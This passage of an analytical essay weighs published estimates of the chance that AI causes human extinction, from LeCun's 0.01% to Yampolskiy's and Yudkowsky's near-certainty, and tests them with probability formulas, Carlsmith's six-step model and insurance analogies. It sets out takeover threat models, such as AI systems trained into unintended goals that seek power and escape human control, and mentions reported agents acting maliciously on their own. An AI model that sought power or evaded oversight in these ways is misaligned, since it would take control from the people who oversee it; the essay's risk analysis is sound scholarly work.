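In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics ended at a median of 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%. The best-known public claims about AI lie well outside that range. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy has put it as high as 99.999999%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given 99.5%.

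### What LeCun, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky claimed

LeCun's number reached the public second-hand, through TechRadar's April 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which gave it as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" without quoting him or naming a period. The asteroid comparison implies a much lower probability than 0.01%. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or one in ten million over a century, which is a thousand times lower.

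LeCun's words are emphatic but contain no figure. In 2023 he called a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly leaps far beyond human ability, "utterly impossible", according to a reader's comment on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). That claim covers only one route to catastrophe. Others limit their scepticism by date, and someone nearly certain that humanity will survive past 2030 could still be undecided about 2100. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks.

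Yampolskiy's estimate differs between reports. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman 99.9% for the next hundred years, according to Business Insider, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) repeats that figure. Axios reports 99.99% and TechRadar 99.999999%, neither with a time period. These figures are equivalent to odds from about 1,000 to 1 to about 100 million to 1. The extra nines look more like emphasis than calculation, so it is fair to read them all as 99%.

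Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter, according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of the profile. Hinton once described Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, denies that Yudkowsky is that confident and calls 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence".

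The book itself predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. It gives no date, and it makes no prediction about a superintelligence built later with better methods.

The 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave the reporter has no such condition, which makes it a much stronger claim. If superintelligence is the only route to disaster, the overall chance of disaster can't exceed the chance that someone builds it. A 99.5% chance of disaster therefore leaves at most a one in 200 chance that a treaty, a ban, a technical dead end or anything else stops superintelligence from being built. A 99.99% chance leaves at most one in 10,000. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wouldn't solve the problem "or even try very hard". But that is a forecast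 about politics, and it needs evidence of its own.

Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 40%. According to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, the other 60% is largely the chance that people will pause AI development.

### The case for control

LeCun first disputes that AI systems would have a motive to take over. He called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" in remarks reported by Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In the 2023 exchange that Mowshowitz collected, he wrote that AI systems "would have to be specifically designed" to dominate people, and that their makers would obviously design them not to.

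According to TechSpot, he also argues that skill with language is not intelligence, so fluent chatbots are weak evidence that human-level AI is near. If progress is gradual, he expects engineers to have time to find and correct the faults in weak systems before anyone builds a strong one. If nobody finds a safe design for strong systems, he wrote, "we won't deploy them".

A rough calculation could justify a probability of catastrophe near 0.01%. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: the designers give an AI harmful goals by mistake, nobody notices in time, and someone deploys it anyway. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.0125%.

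If three failures each have a 5% chance, the chance of all three is 0.0125%, but only if they are independent. Racing makes a company more likely to make mistakes, to miss warnings and to deploy early, so these failures tend to occur together. If the first has a 5% chance but each of the others then has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 1.25%, a hundred times higher.

The argument also assumes that developers can choose an AI's motives. *Munk AI debate*, an essay by a critic who puts the chance of extinction within 50 years above 10%, traces most of the disagreement to this point. According to the essay, LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to make an obedient human-level AI. Nobody has built one, so the design is untested. Axios points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which presumably nobody designed them to do. Those cases count against LeCun's position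 on motives but support his position on warnings, because people noticed the behaviour while AI systems were still too weak to escape human control.

The promise not to deploy an unsafe system is a claim about how companies and governments will behave, and it has to hold for every developer. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post distinguished "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop", and LeCun's argument is of the second kind. He had compared powerful AI to corporations, which law keeps in check, and other commenters replied that the East India companies took over parts of the world.

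### The case against control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) divides the argument for near-certain extinction into two stages. The first is that people will lose control of superintelligent AI because the techniques for controlling it will not be ready in time. The second is that humanity cannot survive alongside an uncontrolled superintelligence. The paper also describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect equally powerful AI equally soon but think its operators will keep control and use it to overpower rival states. So even people who agree about how powerful AI will become disagree about whether humans will keep control of it.

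Yudkowsky and Soares support the first stage by describing how developers train an AI system on data until it performs well, without writing its goals or being able to read them afterwards. A system that passes every test may therefore have goals its makers never intended. For the second stage, they argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference, and that a system much more intelligent than people would win a conflict with them.

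Yampolskiy adds an argument about time. According to Business Insider, he thinks survival depends on writing highly complex software with zero bugs over the next hundred years, which he considers unlikely. A safe system has to stay safe every year, and small yearly risks add up:

| Yearly chance of a fatal failure | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 6.7% | 99.9% |

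This is a good argument for taking small yearly risks seriously, but it supports 99.9% only if the yearly risk stays near 7% for a century. If the risk started there and halved every ten years as engineers learned, the total would be 63%. The argument also treats every bug as potentially fatal, although most bugs in ordinary software do little harm. Yampolskiy would reply that a superintelligence needs only one bug. That may be true of an AI that already has harmful goals and is looking for a way out, but the dispute is about whether such an AI will exist.

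Yudkowsky limits his claim to present methods, so the objection that methods will improve doesn't refute it. But this limit also leaves open how likely they are to improve before someone builds a superintelligence.

### Both claims in the argument-failure formula

The formula needs the chance that the argument fails and the fallback probability if it does. For LeCun's 0.01%, take a 5% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 10%:

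0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.51%

For the opposite claim, take 99%, a 10% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 20%:

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 20% = 91.1%

LeCun's probability of catastrophe rises about fiftyfold, and the chance of survival under Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's claim rises from 1% to almost 9%. On a policy that pays 100 million if the catastrophe happens, the expected loss rises from 10,000 to about 510,000 under LeCun's claim and falls from 99 million to 91 million under theirs. The expected payout of a contract that pays 100 million if humanity survives would barely change under LeCun's claim, but would rise from 1 million to 8.9 million under Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's.

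Other inputs give these results for a stated 0.01%:

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.26% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

And for a stated 99%:

| Chance of a flaw | Fallback 1% | Fallback 20% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 59.5% | 74.5% |

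At the low end, the answer is close to the chance of a flaw multiplied by the fallback, so an error by the same factor in either has about the same effect. LeCun's own number hardly affects the answer, which is still 0.50% if his 0.01% is replaced with one in ten million to match the asteroid risk. At the high end, the fallback matters little as long as the argument is probably sound. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance of survival is 6% to 11% across the whole row.

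Adding more nines to a near-certain estimate of catastrophe makes almost no difference. If the argument behind the estimate has a 10% chance of being flawed, and we would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% without it, then an estimate of 99% falls to 91.1% and an estimate of 99.999999% falls to 92.0%.

The formula also shows how reliable an argument must be for its estimate to hold. With a fallback of 10%, LeCun's figure no more than doubles if the chance of a flaw is at most one in a thousand, roughly the rate suggested earlier for careful scientific papers. With a fallback of 20%, the survival chance implied by 99.999999% no more than doubles only if the chance of a flaw is below about one in 80 million, and no argument about an untested technology is that reliable.

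### Hearing both sides

Each calculation assumes that one speaker has a 95% or 90% chance of being right. The two speakers can't both have such high chances, because their arguments reach opposite conclusions and at most one is sound. A legislator who has heard both has to divide belief among LeCun's argument, the opposing argument and the possibility that both fail. The table uses a probability of catastrophe of 0.01% if LeCun's argument is sound, 99% if the opposing argument is, and 10% if neither is.

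| LeCun's argument sound | Opposing argument sound | Neither sound | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 94% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

Moving one percentage point of belief from LeCun's argument to the opposing one triples the estimate, for the same reason that one high answer dominates an arithmetic mean. To keep the estimate below 1%, a listener must be more than 99% sure that Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy are wrong. That is much stronger than thinking they are probably wrong, and many people who call the argument far-fetched may not have considered which they mean.

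### Where a fallback could come from

The 10% and 20% fallbacks are arbitrary because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk of catastrophe if it is, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But a reader who skips the correction is also choosing a fallback, equal to the expert's stated figure.

Published estimates offer a rough check on the 10% fallback. Using superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 instead would raise LeCun's figure only to about 0.03%. The 2023 survey's median of 5% would raise it to 0.26%, and the mean of 16.2% would raise it to 0.82%. These estimates are probably too low as fallbacks, because some of the people behind them already accept arguments like LeCun's. Suppose a superforecaster thinks such an argument has a 95% chance of being sound and still estimates 0.38%.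 Most of that 0.38% must then come from the remaining 5%, which implies a fallback of about 7%. A 10% fallback is therefore plausible, though a forecaster who trusts LeCun's argument less would have a lower one.

### Does the correction favour the middle?

Doubting every strong argument doesn't have to drag all estimates towards the middle and make moderate people look wise, because the correction pulls a claim towards the fallback, which need not be 50%. After the correction, LeCun's estimate is about 0.5% and the opposing one is 91%, so the two sides' odds still differ by a factor of 2,000, down from about a million.

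The objection is correct that a moderate estimate is no more credible because the correction barely changes it. An estimate of 10% changes little because it is already close to the fallback probability, however poor the reasoning behind it. A person who says 10% after a moment's thought knows less than LeCun, who has an argument that others can examine.

Estimates can also be discounted too much. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* works through 11 claims to reach 42.22%, then lowers this to 17.42% to allow for other considerations. An earlier version cut the estimate more than tenfold, by a method the current version calls "completely wrong". Even the smaller cut is severe. To produce it, the argument-failure formula would need a 59% chance of a flaw if the fallback were zero, and a greater chance if the fallback were higher. Hinton has similarly put the risk above 50% on his own reasoning and at 10%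 to 20% after allowing for what other experts think. Applying the formula to the lower figure would count much of the doubt twice.

### Choosing the number of steps

People who distrust a single number often break it into steps. The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

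| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive but unsafe | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
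| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Changing only the two 40% answers to 57% is enough to raise the product to 10.4%.

Splitting an estimate into steps helps a reader see where people disagree, but the number of steps affects the answer. People tend to avoid giving any step a probability that is tiny or close to 100%, so multiplying enough steps gives a small result whatever the subject. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and noted that a 50% chance at each would give him about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky has used the case to warn against this kind of reasoning.

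The trick also works in the other direction, for someone who lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Here every step gets 80%:

| Number of steps | Catastrophe, if it needs every step | Catastrophe, if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 7% | 93% |

LeCun's side can describe catastrophe as requiring a chain of failures, Yudkowsky's side can describe survival as requiring a chain of successes, and each gets a number that supports its view. If catastrophe requires six equally likely steps, a 0.01% chance of catastrophe implies a probability of only 22% for each step, while a 99% chance implies 99.8%. People who put the chance at 99% therefore have to reject the description of catastrophe as a chain of uncertain steps. They argue that the steps share a common cause and that many different routes lead to catastrophe.

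Carlsmith limits the problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so someone who accepts the first five should give the sixth a higher probability. Estimating the same event through both kinds of chain and investigating any large difference also helps. The argument-failure formula accounts for routes that a chain leaves out. If there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's six steps are the wrong description, and the risk in that case is 10%, his 5.1% estimate becomes 6.1%. An estimate of that size is sensitive to the probabilities in the steps but changes little with this correction.

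### Should any of these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but human extinction by AI has no similar events. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but there is no such theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which a good forecasting record might support.

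One argument is that a forecaster's track record can't support a near-certain claim about AI catastrophe. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows but never reports less than 1%, a tester would need about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Overstating tiny risks is therefore practically undetectable, whereas a forecaster who says 0 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. This gives forecasters who are unsure a reason to report the top of their range.

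This is a problem for the argument-failure formula, which also sets a floor on small probabilities, because no record of scores could show that the floor is too high. The case for a floor depends instead on the earlier evidence about failed arguments, from retractions to physical constants. That evidence supports a minimum chance that an argument is flawed, but it doesn't establish what probability to use if the argument fails.

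Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would burden many people because of a guess. They add that listeners misread estimates of the risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, about a thousand times what they would accept as optimism. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

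A reader replied on Narayanan and Kapoor's page that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also assert. And a policy that works if the risk is negligible should also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in advance by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That rule is reasonable for ordinary regulation, where a government can correct a mistake once the harm appears, but it is weaker for a harm that leaves no one to correct it.

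Their critique succeeds against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement and bases a law on it, but it does not show that a government can do without probabilities. Someone who calls a policy good "even if the risk is negligible" is comparing its costs and benefits at the low end of the range of probabilities. Bradley's insurer, who sets prices using the highest credible estimate, looks at the high end. The two approaches agree on cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, but conflict on expensive ones, such as halting development, where someone has to decide which probabilities are credible.

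Another commenter on the same essay, a sceptic, argued that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which even a better estimate of p(doom) would not show. Asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if people do nothing, but AI risk has none because people create the danger, and making a system do what its users want is part of making any product. The page from If Anyone Builds It, though on the opposite side of the debate, similarly recommends replacing a single p(doom) with several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society.

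### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Many useful habits in this subject come from insurers, such as distrusting estimates of zero and charging more when a risk is uncertain. The comparison with insurance fails where those habits depend on things that only insurers have.

Insurers can test their models against each year's claims, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that learning from failure is impossible by definition when the failure is existential. Years without an AI catastrophe are weaker evidence about the risk than years without a mid-air collision, because the systems that people fear did not exist in those years. The actuaries' formula, which lowers the rate with each claim-free year, assumes that next year's danger resembles last year's.

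Reserves and reinsurance are useless against extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so money spent on the risk can only buy prevention or knowledge. Insurance also works by sharing losses among many people, most of whom are unharmed in any one year, whereas extinction harms everyone at once. Insurers can help with AI disasters that leave survivors.

The standard of safety also differs between insurers and humanity. British regulators let an insurer run a one-in-200 chance of failure each year because its customers can buy cover elsewhere if it fails. LeCun's corrected figure of 0.5%, spread over a century, is about one in 20,000 a year, which an insurer's regulator would consider very safe. But applying the regulators' tolerance to humanity would permit a risk of about 39% per century.

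AI experts share so many sources that a catastrophe modeller would worry. Hurricane scientists also read one another's work, but they can check it against the same storm records. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' estimates depend mostly on the beliefs they held when they joined the community, and they expect the published medians of the 2022 tournament to anchor later estimates. If so, estimates could converge without new evidence, and an insurer who took the narrower range as a sign of better knowledge would lower the premium without justification.

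An underwriter who distrusts every estimate can decline the business or exclude the risk from the policy. A government cannot, because allowing AI development to continue, slowing it and banning it all expose the public to some risk, and people who never agreed to any of them bear the consequences. A government's closest alternative is to delay an irreversible step while gathering information, which has its own disadvantages if rivals do not wait. Gowers made a similar choice on a smaller scale when he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were high.

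Finally, forecasting a hurricane doesn't change its chance of happening, but a government that announces a probability of AI catastrophe may change that probability. The page from If Anyone Builds It warns that if people take a high p(doom) to mean that nobody can prevent the disaster, they may stop trying, which may help bring it about. A very low estimate could do similar damage by making precautions seem pointless. A frightening estimate could also make people careful enough to prove it wrong, as Jones thinks happened with Apollo.
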